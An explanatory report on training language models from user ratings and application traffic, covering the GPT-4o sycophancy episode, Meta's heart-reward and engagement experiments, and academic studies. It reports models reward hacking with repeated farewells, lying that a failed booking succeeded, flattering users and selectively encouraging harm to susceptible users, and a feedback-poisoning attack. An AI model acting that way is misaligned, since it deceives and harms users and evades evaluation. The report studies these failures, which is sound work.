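For example, suppose a flattering response scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary signal but two points higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages it. With the same scores but weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages it. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

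The ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and memory (information about a user from earlier chats). OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the new signal. A few days earlier, OpenAI wrote in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it already used such ratings to teach its models and that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

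OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations didn't track sycophancy, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

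By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to its expert testers
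- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release

All of this feedback came from people using ChatGPT, not from API traffic, so the episode is not evidence that other companies' applications changed GPT-4o. But the same thing could happen if an operator passed its users' ratings to a provider and the provider rewarded highly rated responses. A companionship app would probably push a model toward flattery more strongly than a code editor would.

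### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Meta has published a cleaner test of how user ratings affect a model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a model for the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to "Love reactions", the hearts users can add to a response.

About one response in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, trained on data from paid annotators. They then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

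| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 responses | Helpfulness score | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | About 100 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | About 110 | About 4% lower | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | About 128 | About 16% lower | 2.8% |

The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Safety scores fell in both versions that rewarded hearts. The researchers noticed that their heart model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people rarely give hearts to responses that refuse their requests. It was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

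The farewells were a form of reward hacking. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The aggressive version of Meta's model sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also learned to ask too few questions, with only about half as many follow-ups as the baseline, because hearts tend to come at the end. Cursor's Composer had instead learned to ask too many, because its reward did not penalize questions.

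The increase for the aggressive version is fairly certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 37 percent. The interval for the moderate version is under 1 percent to about 19 percent. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many prompts and habitually add hearts.

Hearts also give some uses more influence than others. They were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Someone who uses the chatbot to check facts and never adds a heart has little influence on how this reward model scores answers.

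### Training for engagement

Meta has also trained chatbots on live traffic to make people use them more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from its Llama 3.1 model, then repeatedly released a version, sampled users' conversations with it, had paid annotators judge alternative responses and trained the next version.

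Eight of these versions followed the public launch in July 2024. In week-long A/B tests, seven of them increased both how regularly people used the chatbots and how much active users did with them. The largest increases were 8.8 percent in regularity and 19.4 percent in amount of use. Increasing use is close to the goal that Ouyang and colleagues had warned about, and a person who spends more time with a chatbot isn't necessarily better off.

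Version 12 was the exception. Use fell by 2.9 percent, even though a reward model trained on user traffic scored it above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testers and specialists, did so only 43.7 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on an imperfect score, and decided to keep later versions below 65 percent.

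One of Meta's A/B tests also helps separate the effect of users' prompts from the effect of their judgments. Meta trained copies of the same model on prompts from either its latest users or users of earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts led to 10.6 percent more use among active users and 1.6 percent more regular use. Because both sets of prompts came from real users, the test doesn't show whether real prompts work better than invented ones.

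In another experiment, they removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The researchers attribute the rise to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the prompts. If they are right, a model can pick up habits from traffic without being rewarded for them.

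The way a company picks prompts can also change whose conversations are used in training. Meta wanted to train on difficult conversations, so it first chose those whose responses had the lowest average scores. This method selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, partly because long conversations got lower scores regardless of quality. Meta then switched to prompts where the scores of different responses varied most.

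Meta tried using thumbs-up ratings and other user signals as rewards but decided against training on them directly. Users often rated only the final answer and not the useful clarifying question before it, so the rating model favoured long answers over questions. Ratings also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Meta kept two signals, the thumbs up and whether the user replied within ten minutes, but used them only to help choose example responses for training. Annotators' judgments remained the main reward.

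### Are users the best judges?

Unlike hired raters, users know what they wanted and are affected by the result. Live traffic can also reveal failures that a company hadn't thought to test for. Nie and colleagues found that their chatbots often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model favoured English. After they trained on examples of the problem, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75 percent to 1.5 percent.

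But companies, rather than users, decide which user actions count. GitHub originally trained Copilot to get as many of its suggestions accepted as possible, then realised that this could favour lots of short, simple ones. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it now also counts how many characters programmers accept and keep. This changed how GitHub interpreted programmers' behaviour, even though their view of good code hadn't changed.

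Even recording a simple yes or no requires choices about what counts as each. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends 12 seconds checking a suggestion before accepting it would be recorded as rejecting it, which would train the model against good suggestions.

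Companies can test their choice of signal. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using Meta AI a week or two later. Their heart model also predicted the rate of hearts in past A/B tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten models. Neither result shows that people got better advice. The first is only a correlation, and continued use itself benefits the company. The second is useful to Meta, but it shows only that the model can predict hearts.

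None of the headline results in these reports measures how users fared later, such as whether the code they kept had security holes or the advice they liked turned out well. Those outcomes are harder to record and may take months to appear, which is too long for a five-hour training cycle.

Companies also choose what to publish. Cursor gave three favourable numbers without margins of error, and no outsider can repeat its test without access to its users. Reports of failures, such as a model saying goodbye to everyone or breaking its own tool calls, are more credible because a company has little reason to invent them. But OpenAI explained its failure only after millions of people could have seen it. A company that trained on its users' feedback and found no benefit would have less reason to publish, so the published results probably make the method look more effective than it usually is.

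## Experiments on training models with user feedback

Outside researchers can't train on a company's live traffic, but they can train small open models on published conversations, change one part of the procedure at a time, and report failed attempts. Most of these experiments use one of two datasets, WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat contains over a million conversations from a chat service that ran on OpenAI's API and was free to people who shared their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, so its conversations are shorter and include more odd or poorly defined requests.

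WildChat is an example of application traffic becoming training data. Companies that did not operate the service, including Meta, have since trained models on what its users wrote.

### Turning replies into labels

To judge a response in an ordinary conversation, researchers look at what the user writes next. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts these follow-up messages into six groups: praise, no feedback, and four kinds of negative feedback. The negative kinds are rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and how to fix it, and asking for something the response left out. Asking for an axis label after receiving a graph, for example, counts as negative feedback on the graph.

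Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the rest. In the hand-labelled conversations, 61 percent of the messages that GPT-4o-mini marked as feedback were feedback, and it detected only 36 percent of all the feedback. At those rates, if 500 messages contained feedback, the model would detect about 180 of them, miss 320 and wrongly mark about 115 others.

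Estimates of how much feedback users give also depend on how feedback is defined. *WildReward* (2026) reports that about 82 percent of follow-ups in a WildChat sample expressed no clear feedback and 17 percent were negative. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader category that includes refinements and clarifications and covers about 36 percent of WildChat follow-ups. Praise makes up no more than about 2 percent of follow-ups in either count. Training on follow-ups therefore mostly means training on complaints, and it misses users who leave after a bad answer.

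### Learning from complaints

A user's complaint shows that a response failed, but it usually doesn't include a better one. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had a model rewrite the response to address the complaint. They used direct preference optimisation to train Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model on WildChat, treating the rewrite as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. To avoid training on OpenAI's outputs, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new responses to them.

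An AI judge compared each model's responses with ChatGPT's original responses in conversations the researchers had kept out of training. The starting model won 32.5 percent of the comparisons and the trained model won 52 percent. Jin and colleagues also trained a version on new responses that Llama wrote without seeing the complaint or the original response, and it won 46.3 percent. That version achieved 13.8 points of the 19.5-point gain, so most of the benefit seems to have come from parts of the procedure other than users' complaints, including real users' requests and a filter that removed poor examples.

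In another comparison, training on filtered rewrites added 23.4 points, while training on unfiltered ones added only 2.5. To pass the filter, a rewrite had to score at least as well as the original on a reward model that also received a summary of the user's preferences. The reward model's scores therefore partly determined which complaints affected training. Jin and colleagues classify feedback that conflicts with "common expectations" as noise to remove, so a filter like this could also discard the reasonable wishes of unusual users.

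Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels altogether. After a conversation, they give the model the user's follow-up and calculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its earlier response if it had known what the user would say. The training signal for a word is:

ln [ P(word, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(word, given the conversation alone) ]

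Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. If the objection lowers the probability of one of the extra words from 0.5 to 0.1, the signal is ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely. Many follow-ups contain no feedback. If the user just changes the subject, for example, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found modest gains from training Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected for signs of feedback. Its scores on five tests of writing, reasoning and following instructions rose by 0.8 to 2.6 points. When they used 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, its score on one instruction-following test rose by 1.4 points, but its score on hard maths and coding questions fell by 0.6. Some of these changes are small enough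 to be due to chance. The selected conversations came from a set containing only about 3 percent of WildChat, so a company that learned mainly from feedback-rich conversations could ignore most of its users.

The same method can change a model quickly when the feedback is consistent. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its starting version more than 85 percent of the time after only 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes, the model's behaviour reversed too. They warn that the method can't by itself distinguish sincere feedback from an attempt to steer a model toward unsafe behaviour.

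### When the signal is too noisy

Liu and colleagues got mixed results. They trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new responses. These are the results for Vicuna with WildChat data, where higher scores are better:

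| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised responses, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Imitate new responses to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Imitate new responses to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, with GPT-4o-mini shown the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the complaints gave the best score on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. Mistral also did best on the short questions this way, but it scored only 31.8 on WildBench, against 56.2 after imitating new responses to random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. If so, feedback from casual chat may also transfer badly to an application whose operator writes detailed instructions.

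Jin and colleagues may have done better because they filtered their rewrites and trained on pairs of better and worse responses, whereas Liu and colleagues had their models imitate the new responses. But the two teams also used different models and tests, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Users also sometimes praise a model for answering a request it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found that this partly explained why the requests behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than average. *WildReward* reports the reverse error, in which users criticise a model for correctly refusing. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses in Liu and colleagues' samples, so this bias affects few examples, but a model learns when to refuse from those examples. Han and colleagues had the same problem with Meta's heart reactions. Removing the affected examples with a safety classifier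 helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

### Training for approval

Months before OpenAI's GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when a model trains only on users' approval. The experiments used Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and other AI models played the users. In each round, Llama talked with these simulated users, received thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and trained on them.

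In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs and rewarded the model for supporting it, and the model learned to encourage these users. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

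Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated users in the second setting susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A small group of susceptible users is enough for training to reward harmful encouragement, provided the model can tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by one point but lowers other users' ratings by one point. Encouraging everybody would change the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it. Encouraging only the susceptible users would raise the average by 0.02 without lowering anyone else's rating. In the experiment, the model identified them from descriptions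 of users' characters, and the result held even when those descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. Requests from real applications could contain similar clues, because operators may include a user's profile or earlier messages.

Ordinary testing would probably miss this behaviour. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. A company looking at average satisfaction would see a slight improvement.

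The researchers tried two kinds of remedy:

- They mixed in conventional safety data, up to 75 percent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could make a company wrongly confident.
- They had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying and learned to discourage people from booking, which the AI judge was worse at noticing.

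These experiments show that the failure is possible, but not how common it would be. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and no real person gave a rating. Meta's live test with hearts had much milder effects, such as unnecessary farewells. But Meta also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and it didn't look for harm to small groups. Williams and colleagues found the problem in Google's Gemma 2 models as well as Llama, including a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

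### The influence of a few users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user with no special access who deliberately tried to change a model through ordinary prompts and ratings. After training on that user's ratings together with many ordinary ones, the model was more likely to accept false claims or write insecure code for anyone who asked, while its general test scores barely changed. Adding more ordinary ratings did little to weaken the effect, which undermines the common assurance that one person's ratings have little influence among many.

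The experiment by Hillel and colleagues has important limits, including its use of small open models and simulated feedback. False claims mostly affected the model's choices between two statements and had much less effect on answers in its own words. Insecure code, however, also appeared in open-ended answers. Commercial providers may also have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. Hillel and colleagues reported the weakness to major providers.

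Some users can have extra influence without anybody trying to manipulate the model. Han and colleagues, for example, raised the share of responses with hearts from about 0.1 to 10 percent in the data for their heart model, because there would otherwise have been very few positive examples. This technique is standard and sensible, but it gave the tastes of people who give hearts far more weight in that data than they had in the traffic.

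One possible defence is to weight people by the quality of their ratings. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a statistical model that estimates how attentive each user is from their choices between pairs of responses. A developer could then give less weight to people who click at random. This should help with careless ratings, but attentive users can still be unrepresentative or try to manipulate the model.

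Limiting each person's contribution is simpler and may improve the model. Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations from 1,268 people produced a better model than training on about the same amount of data from 10 people. Their experiment can't show whether the benefit came from more varied requests or more varied complaints. InstructGPT similarly limited each user ID to 200 prompts.

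### Changing the mix of requests

The experiments so far mostly vary the feedback, not the prompts. If application traffic supplies only prompts, its influence depends on whether a different mix of prompts produces a different model when responses are judged the same way. Few experiments come close to testing this, and the closest measure performance rather than values.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a test of whether developers can raise their rankings by training on data from Chatbot Arena. The researchers trained three versions of a model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training set, which was 0, 30 or 70 percent. On ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, the versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, so most of the gain came from the first 30 percent of Arena data. The gains did not carry over to broader tests.

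*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the prompts. The same Llama 3 model wrote responses to two sets of requests, one from LMSYS and one written by an AI model. Training on the LMSYS requests led to better scores on other LMSYS requests. That fits Meta's finding that training on prompts from recent users increased the use of its character chatbots.

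Together, these results make it likely that a model gets better at the kinds of requests it is trained on. They give no direct evidence of how that training affects what the model says about immigration or how readily it flatters users. A model could become much better at coding without changing its views on anything else.

### From one subject to another

Training on one subject can change what a model says about others, at least when the training responses have a slant. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained three versions of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were in dry academic prose, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The slanted versions moved in the expected directions on topics such as criminal justice and the environment.

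The changes included some extreme statements. On prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, an AI judge scored the original model 0.09 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the version trained on right-leaning economics 0.28. On the corresponding hard-left prompts, left-leaning training raised the score from 0.11 to 0.37. Mixing in generic data didn't remove the broader shift.

Some of the training sets resembled what a business might use. After training on 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for dietary supplements, each with research supporting its claims, the model's score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59. An operator's standing instructions can give thousands of responses a similar sales tone, so training on the whole exchange could spread that tone to other uses.

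Graham and colleagues built on earlier experiments in which training on insecure code made models misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. However, insecure code is unusual training data, and training on ordinary requests to fix a bug may have no such effect. The direction of changes in unrelated behavior can also be hard to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training a model to support certain sports teams changed its answers to nine political questions, with no clear reason for the particular changes.

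In their economics experiment, Graham and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied the answers, but a test of prompts needs the reverse. They also trained the models to imitate the answers, without preference training.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through both stages. They first trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to imitate responses from either WildChat or Alpaca, a collection of artificial tasks. During training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. For the smallest Llama model, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but increased the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

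Bhatia and colleagues attribute this result to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of WildChat's responses and tended to avoid taking sides, so the result doesn't show that WildChat's users were neutral about immigration. A model trained to imitate both the user messages and the AI responses in a company's traffic may pick up the values of the model that wrote the responses. The coding sessions used to train Grok 4.5 could have had this effect, since they also contained AI agents' work.

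Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with UltraFeedback, a common public dataset, and concluded that it rarely changed the models' values much. The preferred and rejected responses in such datasets usually take similar positions, so the preferences teach a model little about which position to take. When the researchers built pairs of responses that took clearly different positions, preference training changed the models' answers. User ratings should therefore affect a model's opinions mainly when users compare responses that express different opinions.

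Their conclusion about ordinary preference data may be slightly too strong. Training on this data with one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27, which is large compared with the 0.38 from WildChat. The increase was only 0.01 when direct preference optimisation was used on the same data. The choice of training method can evidently matter as much as whose preferences are in the data.

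### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changes only the prompts, keeps the judge fixed and then measures values. Researchers could do this by training several copies of a small open model with the same reward model and equal numbers of prompts. One copy would get mostly coding requests, another mostly personal conversations and a third an even mix. Each copy would write its own responses during training, so that the data didn't introduce another model's opinions.

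The researchers would then ask every copy the same questions about contested topics, test it for flattery and refusals, and use a different model to classify the answers. They would need to repeat each training run several times, because two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. With 550 independent questions and about half the answers supportive, a difference between two copies would have to exceed roughly six percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

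Using the same reward model for both copies may not keep the quality of the judgments constant, because the reward model may judge code accurately but personal advice poorly. The copy trained on personal conversations would then learn more of the reward model's mistakes. The researchers could check for this by having people rate samples of both kinds and by repeating the experiment with a second reward model. They could also keep the prompts the same and replace paid raters' judgments with users' judgments, which would separate the effect of what users ask from the effect of what they like.

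If the coding copy's answers on contested topics stayed close to the starting model's, a large share of coding traffic would be less worrying, at least for its effect on values. If the copies differed from each other more than repeated runs of the same training did, the mix of applications would matter even when users never rate anything. A developer would still have to repeat the test on a frontier model with its own traffic, because larger models may be better at separating different kinds of requests.

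## Whose use is counted: evidence from usage data

Nobody has yet tested how the mix of requests in preference training affects a model's values, but OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenRouter publish fairly good data on which requests their users send. Most of these requests probably never become training data, so the people who use models most aren't necessarily the ones whose requests train them.

### What people use models for

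People use ChatGPT mostly for purposes other than work. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a large OpenAI study, reports that messages were split about evenly between work and other purposes in June 2024, but that about 73 percent were probably unrelated to work by July 2025. Work use more than tripled over that year, while other use grew about eightfold. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026 were practical guidance, writing and looking for information. Requests to make, analyse or find images and other media had reached 7.8 percent of messages worldwide, and more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia.

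In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared use of its chat product, Claude.ai, with use of its API. In November 2025, computing tasks, most of them coding, made up 34 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 46 percent of API traffic. Education came second on Claude.ai with 15 percent. Office work, such as handling email and processing documents, reached 13 percent of API traffic.

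According to the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), coding's share of Claude.ai conversations had hardly changed by February 2026, but personal use had grown from 35 to 42 percent. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent), and guidance (11 percent).

Programming makes up a larger share of OpenRouter's traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that it grew from about 11 percent of the platform's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. The mix varied greatly between models. Programming and technology made up over 80 percent of Claude's tokens on OpenRouter, while role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's.

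| Data | Period | Sample | How requests were sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on ChatGPT | April to June 2026 | Messages on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | By topic, and by whether the user wanted information or a finished task |
| Anthropic, January edition | November 2025 | Claude.ai conversations and direct API traffic | Claude matched anonymised transcripts to a standard list of job tasks |
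| Anthropic, March edition | February 5–12, 2026 | 1 million conversations from Claude.ai and direct API traffic | Same method |
| Anthropic, June edition | Spring 2026, sampled every day | Conversations in chat and in Cowork, an agent product | A classifier labelled the main output |
| Aubakirova and colleagues on OpenRouter | Mainly May to November 2025 for tasks | About 0.25 percent of prompts | Google's text classifier read up to the first 1,000 characters |

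None of these datasets represents all application traffic. The ChatGPT data leave out the API and business accounts, and OpenAI (2026) also left out its coding agent, Codex, from its figures on work for early 2026. Anthropic's API data cover only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so they miss customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service. They also include Anthropic's own coding application, Claude Code, which made up a large share of the sample by February 2026. The growth of coding in these data therefore may not come from other companies' products.

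OpenRouter handles other companies' applications, but Chris Clark, its chief operating officer, estimated that it carries only about 1 percent of the world's AI use, according to 新智元's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its task figures come only from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount, and Aubakirova and colleagues excluded prompts without a clear category from most of their analyses. Programming's true share could therefore be less than half.

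The mix of uses in a sample can depend even on the week it was collected. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on break.

Countries rank differently by total use and by use per person. The US, India, Japan, the UK and South Korea had the highest total use of Claude.ai in November 2025. To measure use per person, Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark scored 2.1, so it used Claude about twice as much as its working-age population would predict. Japan ranked only 35th in ChatGPT messages per person in early 2026, although both the product and the measure differ from those in the ranking by total Claude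 use.

OpenRouter assigns traffic to regions by the customer's billing location, so if a company in California runs an app for people in Indonesia, those users' requests count as North American. By late 2025, Asia accounted for about 31 percent of spending, up from 13 percent a year earlier, and Europe for between the mid-teens and the low twenties.

### Users, requests and tokens

In November 2026, automated customers sent 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and accounted for 54 percent of customer spending, but made only 21 percent of requests, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Agents resend earlier instructions, files and results at each step of a task, so their requests are long. In October, the average agentic request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the average human request.

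OpenRouter can't see who is behind an API key, so it scores each key from 0 to 1 using seven signals, including how often it uses tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. A key that scores at least 0.5 counts as agentic, and one below 0.25 counts as human. A person may still be closely supervising an agentic key.

These averages show how much the unit of counting matters. If nine people each send one human-sized request and a tenth person's agent sends 20 agentic ones, the tenth person is 10 percent of the users but accounts for 69 percent of the requests and 98 percent of the tokens. A report could accurately describe the group as mostly casual users if it counts people, or describe its usage as almost entirely agentic if it counts tokens.

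The Claude data have the same problem. In work-related conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many, so one app uses about as many tokens as 15 explanations. Claude Code also splits a coding job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's method labels each call as a separate task.

The relevant measure of usage depends on the kind of training. When a model learns to predict text, as Grok 4.5 probably did with much of Cursor's data, the natural unit is the token, and a few heavy users of agents could supply most of the tokens. Preference training usually samples prompts, so an agentic request with 86,200 tokens may count no more than a one-line question. If the developer also caps the number of prompts from each customer, the mix of training data more closely reflects the number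 of customers.

Much of an agent's text is repeated. 新智元 reports that nearly 70 percent of the tokens in an average agentic request on OpenRouter come from cached prompts, which is text that the provider has already processed and can reuse. A developer that removed repeated text before training would keep far fewer tokens from this traffic than OpenRouter counts.

### From traffic to a training pool

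A group can send a lot of traffic and still supply very little training data. Its share of the pool depends on three quantities: T, its traffic; p, the fraction of that traffic that the provider is permitted to train on; and s, the fraction of the permitted traffic that the provider selects. For group i:

share of the pool = (Tᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ) / Σⱼ (Tⱼ × pⱼ × sⱼ)

The bottom of the fraction adds up the same product for every group. Here is an example with invented figures, in which the provider selects the same fraction of everyone's permitted traffic, so that s cancels out:

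| Group | Traffic | Permitted | Traffic × permitted | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprises | 60% | 2% | 1.2 | About 5% |
| Free-tier developers | 10% | 90% | 9.0 | About 36% |
| Individual coding subscribers | 30% | 50% | 15.0 | About 60% |

Enterprises send six times as much traffic as free-tier developers but supply about an eighth as much training data.

When a group's permission rate is low, a small increase can greatly raise its share of the pool. If enterprises permitted training on 4 percent of their traffic instead of 2, their share would nearly double, to about 9 percent. If free-tier developers went from 90 to 92 percent, their share would rise by less than one point. A provider can therefore change its pool more by persuading a few large companies to share data than by slightly raising a permission rate that is already high.

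Selection can change each group's share of the data just as much. Suppose coding subscribers' requests are so repetitive that the provider discards two thirds of them as near-duplicates and keeps everything else. Their product falls from 15 to 5, which leaves them with about 33 percent of the pool. Free-tier developers now supply most of the data, at 59 percent, and enterprises supply 8 percent, even though the contracts and settings haven't changed.

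Outsiders can estimate only T for real providers, and only roughly. The formula also measures a group's share of the data, not its effect on the model. A thousand requests may teach a model something new if they are unusual, but may change it very little if they resemble the rest of the pool.

### Who the filters leave in

Enterprise exemptions give large organisations a low p, which the contracts firmly support. Usage data suggest which kinds of work the training pool would lose as a result. Office work and automated tasks that need little human involvement, such as replying to customers about a bill, are more common on Anthropic's API than on Claude.ai. A provider that trained only on consumer chats would see less of these uses, but how much less can only be inferred, since many people do their jobs on personal accounts. Individual Claude Code users can also permit training, so exempting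 businesses doesn't necessarily remove much coding.

Users of Google's unpaid API tier have a high p, since using the tier means accepting training on their traffic. Students, hobbyists and small companies probably make up a larger share of these users than of Google's paying customers, but there seem to be no public figures on this.

OpenRouter's usage data provide some evidence that free access changes what people ask for. For most of 2025, programming often made up more than 80 percent of the weekly tokens sent to xAI's models. In late November, when one of the models became free in some consumer applications, the shares of role-play, technology and academic work grew noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues think free access brought in many people who weren't developers. The timing supports this explanation, but they had no comparison group, and a free consumer app may attract different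 people than a free API does.

DeepSeek is a special case because its terms appear to permit training on ordinary API traffic. If its own traffic resembles what people send to its models through OpenRouter, the traffic it could train on would include a great deal of role-play. But other companies can also run DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek doesn't receive all the requests that OpenRouter counts under its name.

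The skew predicted from Google's European exclusion is inferred from the contract and some arithmetic, and no published data confirm it. If operators follow the rules, p is close to zero for unpaid application traffic from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. This should affect some languages much more than others. Spanish and Portuguese would still arrive from Latin America, but nearly all Danish speakers live inside the excluded area. Google's unpaid tier should therefore contain almost no Danish from finished applications, even though Danes use Claude heavily relative to their population, and perhaps other models too. The exclusion isn't industry-wide, since GitHub trains on data from European Copilot users who haven't objected.

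Opt-outs lower p for people who care about privacy, know the setting exists and take the time to change it. Lawyers, doctors and others with duties of confidentiality may opt out more than most, which would leave fewer expert requests in the pool. This is plausible but only an inference, because the usage studies don't compare people who opt out with people who don't. OpenRouter's figures are especially unhelpful because its classifier never processes the prompts of customers who declined to share them.

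Anthropic's comparison of long-standing and new Claude users provides indirect evidence about exemptions for older accounts, such as Cursor's. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38 percent of their conversations, compared with 44 percent for the newest users, and their requests tended to need more education to understand. An exemption for older accounts would therefore probably remove some of the more experienced users from the data. Cursor's customers may not follow the same pattern, since nearly all of them are programmers.

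The best evidence concerns users' willingness to rate answers, because Meta found that hearts are especially common in emotional conversations. When a developer trains on users' ratings, the formula must also include the fraction of conversations that people rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 percent of conversations are emotional and get three hearts per 1,000 responses, while the other 80 percent get one per 1,000. If all the conversations are equally long, the emotional ones supply 43 percent of the hearts.

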